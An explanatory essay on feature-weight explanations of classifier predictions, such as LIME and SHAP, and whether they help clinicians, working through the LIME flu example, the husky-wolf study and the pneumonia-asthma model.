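# Feature-weight explanations of classifier predictions and whether they serve clinicians and other experts

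## What a feature-weight explanation is and what an expert could want from it

A feature-weight explanation is a short list or bar chart of the inputs that most influenced one prediction by a computer model. The model is usually a classifier, which sorts cases into categories, such as infection or no infection, and often gives a probability. Each input is called a feature, such as a symptom, a laboratory value or a word in a document. The best-known illustration shows a prediction of flu, with "sneeze" and "headache" counting for it and "no fatigue" counting against it.

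In medicine, these lists mostly appear in decision support systems, software that gives a professional a prediction or recommendation and leaves the decision to them. In *Multiple stakeholders drive diverse interpretability requirements for machine learning in healthcare*, Imrie, Davis and van der Schaar call feature-based explanations the most common type and observe that medicine has adopted few others. The hope is that a doctor who sees what a prediction is based on will know when to act on it. Doctors may like the lists, however, without making better decisions because of them.

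### Weight and contribution

Logistic regression is the simplest classifier that shows where the numbers come from. It multiplies each feature by a fixed number, the feature's weight, adds up the products and a constant, and treats the total as the log-odds of the diagnosis. (The odds are the chance that the patient has the disease divided by the chance that they do not. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio, so that zero means fifty-fifty.) Take an invented model of some infection:

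log-odds = −4.6 + 1.2 × fever + 0.04 × age

Fever is 1 if the patient has it and 0 if not, and age is in years. A fever multiplies the odds by about 3.3, and each year of age multiplies them by about 1.04. The weights don't show which feature is more important, even though fever's is thirty times as large, because one is for having a fever and the other is for a single year of age. Measuring age in decades would raise its weight to 0.4 without changing any prediction.

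Suppose that a patient is 80 and has a fever, that half of all patients have a fever, and that the average age of all patients is 50. How far each feature moves this patient's prediction depends on the starting point, which is usually the average patient. A feature's contribution is then its weight times the difference between this patient's value and the average value.

| Feature | Weight | This patient | Average | Contribution to the log-odds |
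|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fever | 1.2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.2 × 0.5 = 0.6 |
| Age | 0.04 per year | 80 | 50 | 0.04 × 30 = 1.2 |

The feature with the smaller weight has the larger contribution. The two contributions also account for the whole prediction. The average log-odds are −2.0, a probability of about 12%, and adding 0.6 and 1.2 gives this patient log-odds of −0.2, a probability of about 45%.

*Feature Importance versus Feature Influence and What It Signifies for Explainable AI* (Främling, 2023) draws this distinction for linear models, calling the two quantities importance and influence, and illustrates it with a student's average grade. The weight of a course is its number of credits, but we can't say which course pulled the student's average up or down until we choose a group of students to compare with. Similarly, if the 80-year-old patient is compared with patients in a geriatric ward where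 the average age is 78, age contributes 0.08, while fever still contributes 0.6 if it is just as common there. Fever now ranks above age, although neither the model nor the patient has changed. For a patient of exactly 50 in the original population, age would contribute zero, which a doctor could easily misread as meaning that the model ignores age.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the 2017 paper that introduced the SHAP family of methods, gives the same formula but requires the features to be independent of one another. If fever were more common among older patients, there would be more than one defensible way to split the credit between fever and age. The sum also holds only for log-odds, whereas doctors tend to think in percentages. In percentages, a feature's contribution depends on the order in which the features are counted. Fever raises the probability from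 12% to 20%, a gain of 8 points, if it is counted before age, and from 31% to 45%, a gain of 14, if it is counted after. Shapley values, a rule from game theory, average the contribution over the possible orders.

### Where the numbers come from

Anyone can read the weights of a logistic regression directly from the model. A neural network, or a forest of several hundred decision trees, has no single number for the effect of a fever, because that effect may depend on the patient's age, blood pressure and much else. Such a model is called a black box because a person cannot follow its workings by inspection. Researchers estimate feature weights for these models afterwards, or "post hoc". LIME fits a small linear model to the black box's behaviour near one case and reports the small model's weights. SHAP divides the prediction among the features by Shapley values. The doctor sees much the same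 bar chart as for a logistic regression, but the bars describe a simplification of the model.

The simplification usually leaves something out. Imrie and colleagues point out that features often act jointly, and that methods that isolate the effect of each feature do not directly show the combinations. They give two reasons against the remedy of using only models that people can read: black boxes have become the default for images and text and predict better in some other settings too, though "far from always", and even a readable model can have a rationale too complicated to follow.

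Explanations can also be local, covering one prediction, or global, summarising the whole model. One way to get a global ranking is to shuffle a feature's values among the patients and see how much the model's errors increase. Another is to average the size of a feature's contributions over all patients, ignoring the sign. In the example above, fever contributes either +0.6 or −0.6 to every prediction, so its average size is 0.6. Främling doubts that such averages should be called importance, since they are calculated from influence. A global ranking can help a hospital judge whether a model relies on sensible features, but a doctor cannot learn from it which features led to the prediction for a particular patient.

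*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) collected 82 studies in which people evaluated explanations from a working healthcare model. Feature importance appeared in 58 of them and was the only kind of explanation in 36. The figure of 58 includes highlighted regions on scans and X-rays as well as lists of named features, so it somewhat overstates how common the lists are. SHAP was the most used method, and 69 studies used only local explanations.

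That count also covers only studies that had an explanation to evaluate, and many clinical models have none. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction*, a review of 169 studies of kidney-disease models, found an explicit explanation method in only 16. When developers do add an explanation, they usually choose a feature ranking. In *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a review of 121 studies, 61 used some explanation method, and 45 of those used feature rankings.

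### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation can fail by misdescribing the model or by seeming wrong to the expert. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning, from plausibility, which is how convincing people find it. For an expert, plausibility depends largely on whether the explanation matches what they expected to see.

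Suppose a model predicts infection mainly from the time a blood test was ordered, because staff order tests at three in the morning only for patients who already look very ill. A list headed by "test ordered at 03:00" would be faithful to the model, even though it would look absurd. It would help the doctor more than a medically plausible list headed by "fever" and "raised white-cell count", which would misdescribe the model. The faithful list reveals that the model is partly relying on the staff's own suspicions. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) makes the general point that an unfaithful but plausible explanation may deceive users about how a model works.

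Researchers test plausibility by asking experts what they think of the explanation or, as *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) describes for text, by comparing the words the model highlights with the words a human annotator highlighted. They test faithfulness on the model itself. In a deletion test, they remove or mask the features at the top of the list and check whether the prediction changes substantially, as it should if the list is right. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, note that the results of faithfulness tests can depend on how researchers alter the features and that different measures of faithfulness can conflict for the same explanation.

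The problem is much smaller when the weights come from the model itself. A complete list of a logistic regression's contributions is faithful by construction. If the model has fifty features, though, a list of the top five can still omit a large combined contribution from the other forty-five.

An expert's approval of an explanation is evidence that the explanation is plausible. The expert cannot see inside the model any better than anyone else, so cannot directly verify that the explanation is faithful to it.

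### What it can mean to satisfy an expert

Clinicians ask for this kind of information. Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025), in *Before the Clinic*, draw on interviews by Tonekaboni and colleagues in which one intensive-care clinician "would want to know the equation to know what the weights are". A SHAP chart would not quite meet this request, since it shows contributions rather than weights. Another clinician thought a bare number would count for less in a decision than a number whose meaning they understood. The interviewees also regarded a statement of the model's certainty, which a list of features does not provide, as a sort of explanation.

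These are stated wishes, and meeting them could have several effects. Researchers measure at least six, and they are easy to run together.

Satisfaction is the simplest measure. After using the system, participants rate how satisfied they are with the explanation, usually on an agreement scale. The rating reflects how the experience felt, so a participant can give the highest rating to a list of feature weights that misled them.

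Understanding can also be measured by asking participants to rate their own, but a test is better because, as Baer and colleagues report from earlier research, people often think they understand more than they can demonstrate. In a forward simulation test, the participant sees a case and its explanation and predicts the model's output. Someone who understands how the model works should do better than chance. A doctor who understands a model perfectly well may still conclude that it is no good.

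Trust, too, is an attitude. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues use the definition "perceived confidence in a system's competence", and researchers mostly measure it with questionnaires. More trust is good only to the extent that the system deserves it, so a list that raises trust in a poor model does harm.

Influence concerns what people do. When the decision is a number, a convenient measure is the weight of advice. The participant gives a first answer, sees the advice and gives a final answer:

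weight of advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

A doctor who plans 10 units of insulin, sees a recommendation of 20 and settles on 14 has moved four of the ten units towards the advice, which gives a weight of 0.4. A weight of 0 means that the doctor ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it. This weight is unrelated to the weight of a feature. It is undefined when the doctor's first answer equals the advice. If a study does not collect a first answer, researchers can compare the doses that doctors prescribe with and without the advice. Neither method shows whether the change improved the dose.

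That requires measuring accuracy, the share of decisions that agree with some standard of correctness, such as a confirmed diagnosis or the verdict of a panel of specialists. Accuracy is the closest measure to what patients care about, but a single total can hide how the doctors reached it. Imagine a model that is right in 80 cases out of 100 and doctors who on their own are right in 70. A doctor who accepts every recommendation will be right in 80 cases, a gain of ten, but will catch none of the model's 20 errors. To do better than the model, the doctor has to reject more wrong recommendations than right ones.

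Studies therefore also need to measure whether experts reject wrong advice. Following a model when it is wrong is called over-reliance, and a study can detect it only by including cases in which the advice is wrong and reporting them separately. Experimenters often use vignettes, written patient cases that stand in for real patients, because they can then choose which recommendations are wrong. Rejecting wrong advice is arguably the most important outcome for the case in favour of explanations, because if a doctor accepts good and bad advice alike, the list of feature weights has not helped them tell the two apart.

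Researchers have studied some of these outcomes more than others. In the review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues, the table of measured properties lists 29 studies under trust, 23 under the user's performance, 11 under satisfaction and two under reliance. The count for reliance probably understates the work on over-reliance, because the reviewers excluded experiments with simulated AI, and scripting the advice is the easiest way to include a deliberate error. The studies also tend to be small. Of the 41 that were purely quantitative, 21 had 16 participants or fewer.

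### Comparing the same advice with and without a list

A doctor who sees a feature-weight explanation nearly always sees the model's prediction too, and any improvement in the doctor's accuracy may come entirely from the prediction. Suppose doctors diagnose 70 of 100 vignettes correctly on their own, 78 when they see the prediction, and 78 when they see the prediction with a list of features. The prediction accounts for all eight additional correct diagnoses. A study that ran only the first and last of these conditions would correctly report that explainable AI raised accuracy by eight points, but most readers would wrongly credit the list.

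Only the comparison between the second and third conditions isolates the effect of the explanation, and only if the advice is the same, the cases are the same or equivalent, and who sees the list is decided at random. The common definition of performance does not require any of this. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues define it as how well the user does the task with the system, "prediction+explanations". A hospital could reasonably want to know this before buying a system, but it does not show whether the explanation was worth including.

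The same reasoning applies to the other outcomes. Doctors may trust the model more because its predictions look accurate, and they may change doses because a recommendation appears on the screen. If each doctor judges the same case twice, first without the list and then with it, the second look may help even without the list. It is therefore better for researchers to vary the order or give different doctors different versions.

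Even a clean comparison leaves some doubt about why a list of feature weights helped. A list with "lactate 4.1" at the top may remind a doctor of a laboratory result they had overlooked, which could improve the decision without improving the doctor's understanding of the model. The reason for the improvement hardly matters to the patient, but it matters to anyone choosing what to display, because a plain note of the abnormal results might have helped as much.

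## The flu example in the LIME paper

*Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, introduced LIME and illustrates it with a flu prediction. In the figure, a model predicts flu from five facts about a patient: sneeze, weight, headache, no fatigue and age. LIME picks out sneeze, headache and "no fatigue", with evidence for flu in green and evidence against it in red. According to the caption, "a doctor can make an informed decision about whether to trust the model's prediction" with this information.

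The reasoning is that doctors know a good deal about flu and can check the listed symptoms against that knowledge. In *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, a plain-language introduction to the method published by O'Reilly, the same researchers write that the doctor can now trust the model "or not", so they weren't simply trying to make doctors trust models more.

*Reporting on Decision-Making Algorithms and some Related Ethical Questions* (Otjacques, 2017) gives a natural reading of the figure, which is that the doctor will probably trust the prediction if the explanation fits his expertise and experience. The doctor is then checking whether the explanation is plausible, and a plausible explanation can accompany a wrong prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues give an example. Shown a photograph of an acoustic guitar, an image classifier gives "electric guitar" a probability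 of 0.32 and "acoustic guitar" 0.24. LIME traces the mistake to the fretboard. The researchers think that such an explanation increases trust in the classifier even though its top answer is wrong, because the mistake is reasonable. This seems right if the question is whether to use the classifier at all. But the explanation doesn't help someone who needs to know which kind of guitar is in the photograph, and a doctor treating one patient is in much the same position.

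### How LIME calculates the weights

LIME explains a prediction using only the model's inputs and outputs. It runs the model on altered copies of the case, records the predictions and fits a simple formula to them.

LIME first describes the case as a list of features that are each either on or off. The features are the words in a document or, in a photograph, patches of similar pixels that LIME can grey out. The model may use a less readable input, such as long strings of numbers that encode the words, so LIME converts each altered copy of the case back into that format before getting a prediction.

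LIME makes each copy by switching off a random selection of the features that are on. It never adds features, so a word that isn't in the document, or a symptom that isn't in the patient's record, won't appear in any copy.

Copies that resemble the original case count for more. Ribeiro and colleagues give each copy a proximity weight:

proximity weight = exp(−D² ÷ σ²)

Here D is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows. LIME then looks for the linear model that best reproduces the black box's predictions, which means the one with the smallest weighted squared loss:

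loss = sum over all copies of: proximity weight × (black box's prediction − linear model's prediction)²

Squaring makes large errors count disproportionately, and the proximity weights make errors close to the original case count most.

Finally, LIME limits the list to K features, because a document of several hundred words would otherwise produce several hundred weights. It selects the features with the lasso, a kind of regression that pushes small weights to zero, and then recalculates their weights by least squares. Choosing K means judging how much a reader can take in, and the researchers left comparing different values to later work.

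The calculation is quick for most models. With 5,000 copies, LIME took less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees, but about ten minutes to explain one by an image network.

### A toy flu model

Suppose a hypothetical black box uses only the figure's three symptoms. The patient sneezes, has a headache and is not tired, and the model puts the probability of flu at 0.70. Switching off "no fatigue" makes the patient tired. With three features there are only eight copies, counting the original, so we can use each once instead of drawing at random. We'll halve the proximity weight for every feature removed, as the formula above does if D² is the number of features removed and σ² is about 1.44.

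| Sneeze | Headache | No fatigue | Black box's probability of flu | Proximity weight | Linear model's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 0.70 | 1 | 0.65 |
| on | on | off | 0.80 | 1/2 | 0.75 |
| on | off | on | 0.10 | 1/2 | 0.20 |
| off | on | on | 0.20 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| on | off | off | 0.20 | 1/4 | 0.29 |
| off | on | off | 0.30 | 1/4 | 0.39 |
| off | off | on | 0.05 | 1/4 | −0.16 |
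| off | off | off | 0.10 | 1/8 | −0.06 |

The best-fitting linear model starts from a constant of −0.06, adds 0.36 for sneeze and 0.46 for headache, and subtracts 0.09 for "no fatigue". Before rounding, these figures add up to 0.65. A bar chart of the weights looks just like the published figure, with two green bars and a short red one.

The weight for sneeze is an average of the differences that sneezing makes in the table. Sneezing adds 0.50 if the patient has a headache, whether or not the patient is tired. Without a headache, it adds 0.05 if the patient is not tired and 0.10 if the patient is. The proximity weights make these four cases count in the ratio 4 : 2 : 2 : 1, so the average is

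(4 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.10) ÷ 9 = 0.36

The linear model is fairly accurate near the patient, predicting 0.65 where the black box gives 0.70. It is very inaccurate further away, and gives a negative probability for a patient who neither sneezes nor has a headache. LIME does not guarantee accuracy for such patients. In O'Reilly's introduction, the researchers warn that the three highlighted symptoms may describe the model well for patients similar to this one but probably not for all patients.

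What counts as similar depends on σ, which the doctor never sees. If all eight copies count equally, the weights become +0.29, +0.39 and −0.09, and the linear model's prediction for the patient falls to 0.60. If only the closest copies count, the weights approach +0.50, +0.60 and −0.10. The model, the patient and the order of the symptoms stay the same, but the bar for sneeze can be anywhere between 0.29 and 0.50.

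More seriously, the list omits the interaction between sneezing and headache. Sneezing alone raises the model's probability of flu from 0.10 to 0.20, but in a tired patient with a headache it raises it from 0.30 to 0.80. No single weight can express both effects. If the doctor learns that the patient is sneezing because of hay fever, she may want to discount the sneeze. Using the list, she would subtract 0.36 from 0.70 and get 0.34, but the black box gives 0.20 for the same patient without the sneeze. If she also discounted the headache, she would subtract more than 0.8 in total and get a negative probability. The sentence "the model mostly predicts flu when sneezing and headache occur together" would help her more than the three weights.

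Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a faithful linear explanation may not exist if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case. They suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and showing the result to the user, but the flu figure doesn't include this measurement.

Limiting the list to K features can also mislead. If K were 2, "no fatigue" would disappear from the toy list, and the doctor would see only evidence for flu. In the published figure, weight and age are among the model's inputs but not on the list, and a reader can't tell whether the model ignores them or they narrowly missed being included.

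### What the paper tested

Ribeiro and colleagues ran their experiments on text and photographs. None of the experiments involved a flu model, medical data or clinicians. They mention medicine in their conclusion only as an area for future work.

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin began with simulated users, simple programs that apply a fixed rule to each explanation. To test faithfulness, they trained logistic regressions and decision trees to classify book and DVD reviews using at most ten words per review, so that they knew exactly which words mattered. LIME recovered more than 90% of those words. This is good evidence that the method works on models simple enough to read directly, but people need it for models that are too complex to read.

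Another simulation dealt with individual predictions. The researchers labelled a random quarter of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. The simulated user knew which features were untrustworthy but otherwise saw only the explanation. It subtracted the weights of the untrustworthy features on LIME's list and rejected the prediction if the linear model's output changed. It judged predictions more accurately with LIME than with any of the three alternatives, one of which listed features at random. So LIME's lists contained the information needed to make these judgements, but a person would also have to work out which features to distrust.

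In another simulation, the researchers tested how well a simulated user could choose the better of two models. They added ten artificial words that were associated with one class in the training and validation data but not in the test data. They then trained pairs of random forests with almost identical validation accuracy but test accuracy that differed by at least 5%. The user picked the better forest more often with LIME than with a method that removes the most influential words one at a time.

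The first experiment with people used a well-known collection of newsgroup posts about Christianity and atheism. The word "Posting", which comes from the message header, appears in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those are in the atheism class, so a classifier trained on these posts can score well by using the headers. The researchers trained one classifier on the original posts and another on a cleaned version. They also collected 819 web pages about each subject to test the classifiers on text from outside the collection.

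| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on the original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Trained on the cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing between the two classifiers by the usual test accuracy would pick the wrong one. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with six words in each explanation, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The experiment combined two explanation methods with two ways of selecting the documents, and 100 workers took part in each of the four settings. Workers did well in all four, and best with LIME's explanations of documents selected to cover as many influential words as possible. No group chose using only the documents and predictions, so the experiment doesn't measure how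 much the explanations added to what readers could have noticed without them.

In the second experiment, crowd workers tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words that it should not use. Ten workers each looked at ten documents with ten highlighted words, and the researchers trained a new classifier without the words each worker marked. Five more workers did the same for each of those ten classifiers, and five more for each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Although the workers had no training in machine learning and never saw the web pages, accuracy on those pages improved after less than 11 minutes of work per classifier. The workers also largely agreed on which words to remove. When LIME's documents covered the influential words, the workers removed 200 words on average, 174 of which were chosen by at least half of them.

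In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell huskies from wolves. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to call any animal in snow a wolf. The researchers showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. Then they saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations, which were highlighted patches of the image, and answered again.

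| | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

It seems very unlikely that a second look at the same ten photographs would by itself have raised the mentions of snow from 12 to 25, although no group took a second look without explanations. The fall in trust is harder to interpret because the students saw only a bad classifier. The explanations could have made them more suspicious of classifiers in general, rather than of this one in particular. Including a sound classifier in the experiment would have shown whether that happened.

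All three experiments with people concerned trust in a model, whereas the flu figure concerns trust in one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish the two on their first page. Their only evidence about individual predictions comes from the simulated users, so their claim about the doctor was a conjecture when they published it. Only later work, such as the strep-throat experiment described below, tested a similar chart on a real throat infection.

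### What a doctor would still want to know

A general practitioner who sees the flu list during a consultation might well ask why the model predicts flu and not a cold. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, reports that most writers think all why-questions contain a contrast of this kind, even if the person asking leaves it unstated. For example, "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" could mean why she didn't leave it shut or why nobody else opened it, and the answers would differ.

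When a model has several possible diagnoses, LIME explains each one separately, so the flu list shows what raises or lowers the probability of flu against all the other diagnoses combined. If sneezing raises a model's probability of flu from 0.10 to 0.20 and its probability of a cold from 0.20 to 0.60, the flu list would correctly show sneeze in green. But a cold has gone from twice as likely as flu to three times as likely, so a doctor deciding between the two would draw the wrong conclusion from the green bar.

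The doctor could ask for a second list, for colds, and compare the two. One list is enough if a model chooses between only two classes, as in the newsgroup experiment, because evidence for one class is evidence against the other. The flu figure doesn't specify the alternatives to flu.

Doctors often choose between diagnoses based on findings that are absent. *Explanations based on the Missing* (2018) gives the example of a patient with a cough, a cold and a fever, which fit both flu and pneumonia. The doctor diagnoses flu because the patient has no sputum or chills. The paper calls such findings "pertinent negatives", a term from medicine, and proposes a method that looks for them. LIME only switches off features that are already on, so it can list an absent finding only if somebody has coded the absence as a feature, as with "no fatigue".

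The doctor's knowledge is supposed to make the list useful, so the table below compares the figure with what a doctor might know. It uses *Is it a cold or flu?*, a graphic by the CDC, the American public-health agency.

| Finding | In colds | In flu | Role in the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneezing | common | sometimes | counts for flu |
| Headache | rare | common | counts for flu |
| Fatigue and weakness | sometimes | usual | absence counts against flu |
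| Fever | rare | usual | not among the inputs |

Headache and fatigue agree with the figure, but sneezing points towards a cold. The figure is only schematic, so its medical accuracy isn't a test of LIME, but the comparison shows how difficult the doctor's task is. She can't tell from the green bar whether the model has made a mistake or is comparing flu with good health, in which case sneezing would be evidence for flu.

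Research on flu wouldn't settle the matter for her either. In *Does this patient have influenza?*, Call, Vollenweider and colleagues (2005) reviewed studies of how well symptoms identify the disease. In patients aged 60 or over, they report a likelihood ratio of 0.47 for sneezing, which means that it roughly halved the odds of flu. But *Predictive Symptoms and Signs of Laboratory-confirmed Influenza*, a study of outpatients in Taiwan, found that the combination of fever, cough and sneezing was good evidence for flu. Sneezing may well count for or against flu depending on the patient's age and other symptoms, and a list with one weight for sneezing can't show this. SHAP has the same problem because it also gives each feature one number.

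How useful headache is for diagnosing flu depends on the alternative diagnosis. It helps to tell flu from a cold but hardly helps to tell it from other illnesses that resemble flu. In *Clinical prediction rules combining signs, symptoms and epidemiological context to distinguish influenza*, Michiels, Thomas and colleagues (2011) analysed 4,584 patients with a flu-like illness and sudden fever whom Belgian general practitioners had swabbed for flu. Headache was present in 79.6% of those who turned out to have flu and 73.1% of those who did not. After adjustment for other findings, headache multiplied the odds of flu by only 1.16, which was not statistically significant.

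A doctor would also want to know how common flu is at the moment. In the Belgian study, 64% of the patients tested positive during an epidemic and 25% before or after one. An epidemic multiplied the adjusted odds of flu by 6.28, more than any symptom did. Cough came next at 2.59, followed by a temperature above 37.8°C at 2.13. If a model has no feature for whether there is an epidemic, its list for a given set of symptoms will be the same in January and in July. A developer could solve this by adding one, and it would probably top the list.

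More generally, the list can rank only what somebody entered. The inputs in the figure do not include fever, cough or contact with other sick people, although Michiels and colleagues found all three useful. Outside an epidemic, the absence of both cough and fever lowered the probability of flu from 25% to 7%. A doctor who relies on the list has to notice for herself that the inputs leave out the patient's temperature.

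Finally, she has to decide what to do. Call and colleagues concluded that symptoms are not particularly useful for confirming or excluding flu. They advised clinicians to find out whether flu is circulating locally and then either treat patients who have a flu-like illness or use a rapid test. CDC's *Cold Versus Flu* says it can be difficult or even impossible to tell the two apart by symptoms alone, and directs readers to tests. If that's right, a reminder to order a test could help the patient more than an explanation of why the model output 0.70. Ribeiro and colleagues never claimed that LIME would recommend a next step, so this criticism applies to the figure as a picture of what doctors need, not to the algorithm.

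### Lipton's criticism and a reply

Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, complained that researchers were building explanation methods without finding out what the explanations were for. Without knowing that, nobody can say whether a method has succeeded. The title comes from an invented speech in which a researcher insists that doctors will never accept a cancer prediction without knowing the reasons for it. Lipton had heard versions of this speech throughout the field, but noted that few of the people giving it had asked doctors what they wanted. He also wrote that some papers offered only an appealing picture as proof that a model was interpretable.

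Lipton doesn't discuss the flu figure. The LIME paper includes many experiments as well as the figure, but the doctor in the figure is imaginary, and the paper doesn't report that anyone asked a real doctor whether a list of symptoms would help.

His technical point applies to LIME more directly. The weights in a linear model do not distinguish essential correlations from spurious ones or show what causes what, although people often call these models interpretable because each weight belongs to a feature. LIME's explanation is a linear model, so it has the same weakness. The same bar, with a weight of +0.46 for headache, could appear because flu causes headaches or because a clinic recorded headaches only when it already suspected flu.

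Lipton disagreed with the opposite view, that machines need not explain their decisions because humans can't explain theirs either. He argued that people do explain their actions, by drawing on their knowledge of how the world works. He wanted researchers to establish which kind of explanation doctors and others were asking for, and whether a model trained on correlations could ever supply it.

The best reply is that an explanation can be useful even while these questions are unsettled, because it can expose an absurd feature. Ribeiro and colleagues cite a dataset in which the patient's ID number was strongly correlated with the diagnosis. A model that used the ID would do very well in testing and fail on new patients. This would be very hard to discover from the predictions, but anyone who saw "patient ID" at the top of a list of features would know that something was wrong. Relying on the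 header word "Posting" or the snow behind the wolves is the same kind of error. As Lipton says, the linear model could not identify these spurious correlations, but people could recognize them by reading it. Crowd workers with no technical training were able to act on the newsgroup explanations.

This is a good argument for showing feature lists to whoever checks a model before a hospital uses it, because that person can remove the patient ID and retrain the model. It's a weaker argument for showing them to the doctor in the figure, who has one patient and can only disregard the prediction. It also applies only to features that look absurd. Sneeze, headache and "no fatigue" all seem medically sensible. Sneezing is the questionable one, but a doctor would have no reason to question it unless she knew the likelihood ratios for different age groups and which illnesses the model was comparing.

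## Pneumonia and asthma: doctors reading a model's exact weights

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh were considering a clinical trial of a neural network that would help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. They dropped the network after finding that a simpler, readable model had learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) describe the episode and train a new, readable and accurate model on the same patients. Its weights are exact, unlike the approximate ones in a LIME chart, so the explanation method can't be the cause of any trouble a reader has with them.

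### The asthma rule

The project's aim was to identify patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the data, which cover 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988. Clinical experts chose 46 features, including age, asthma and laboratory values. The models predicted whether a patient would die in hospital, as about 11% did.

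One of the methods produced if-then rules. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) gives the example of predicting high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. The project's clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among the patients a model classified as low-risk. One version of the rule system achieved this: it put 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients in the low-risk group, and 15 of them died.

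On one of the project's datasets, the rule system learned that a history of asthma meant lower risk. According to Caruana and colleagues, the pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment was so effective that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the rule to send them home would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk.

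The paper doesn't report how many patients with asthma went to intensive care, so it's hard to tell how much of the pattern the treatment explains. Admission practices may also have contributed. If doctors admit people with asthma even when their pneumonia is mild, asthmatic inpatients will be less ill on average than other inpatients. In either case, the rule would be dangerous for admission decisions. Ambrosino and colleagues had already warned that a model trained only on inpatients learns who is at low risk in hospital, and that using it to send people home assumes they would do equally well at home.

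Caruana and colleagues don't name the person who spotted the rule, but the project team included physicians, and the rule contradicts what any physician would expect. The team reasoned that if the rule system had learned the pattern, the neural network had surely learned it too. They knew several ways to repair the network, such as removing asthma from its inputs, but they were more worried about dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. For instance, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk.

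The team therefore continued only with readable models such as logistic regression. The logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the team could correct it by changing one weight from negative to positive or zero.

This caution reduced accuracy somewhat. On one dataset, the network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. (AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing scores 0.5.) On the 14,199 patients described above, the gap was only about 0.02. Cooper and colleagues compared eight methods on those patients, including these two, and found that their error rates in identifying likely survivors were all within 1% of one another.

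### How an additive model works

The 2015 model is a generalized additive model with pairwise terms. It calculates a patient's risk as a sum:

log-odds of death = constant + curve for age + curve for asthma + … + surface for age and cancer + …

Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no pairwise terms, so each extra year of age has to add the same amount. The pneumonia model's curve for age can instead follow the data. It is flat at about −0.27 until 50, crosses zero at around 70 and reaches +0.35 at 86. Leaving the pairwise terms aside, an 86-year-old's odds of dying in this model are almost twice those of a 40-year-old with the same other findings.

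Each curve averages zero over the training patients, so a doctor can read the contribution of a patient's age from the curve. For a black-box model, LIME and SHAP have to estimate that contribution.

Caruana and colleagues built the curves from small decision trees. They repeated the training on 100 random resamples of the patients and used the variation between the results to compute error bars. They then looked for pairs of features that explained some of the remaining error, and kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs. The model has 46 curves and 10 surfaces, one for each pair, so a person can look at all 56 terms.

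The surfaces represent combinations that a single weight can't, like sneezing and headache in the toy flu model above. For patients without cancer, the risk rises with age, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest. The drawback is that age no longer has a single contribution, because part of its effect is in its own curve and part is in the surfaces it shares with other features.

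The additive model had an AUC of 0.858 on the test patients, compared with 0.849 for LogitBoost (a boosting method), 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. According to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, the additive model is also as accurate as the best neural networks from the original project. Logistic regression probably did worse partly because experts had divided age and other measurements into clinically meaningful bands for it. When Caruana and colleagues gave the additive model the same bands, its AUC fell by about 0.01.

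### Why an exact weight can mislead

The new model learned that asthma lowers risk, just as the old ones had. A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the weight can be exactly right and still lead a doctor to the wrong decision. Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die, wherever they are treated. Of those with asthma, 20% would die if treated at home, but only 6% die with intensive care.

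| Patients | Die | Log-odds of death | Difference from patients without asthma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without asthma | 11% | −2.09 | |
| With asthma, in intensive care | 6% | −2.75 | −0.66 |
| With asthma, at home | 20% | −1.39 | +0.70 |

If every patient with asthma in the records went to intensive care, a model trained on those records will give asthma a weight of −0.66. That weight correctly describes the model and the patients it learned from. But a doctor deciding whether to send someone home needs the +0.70, which can't be calculated from the records.

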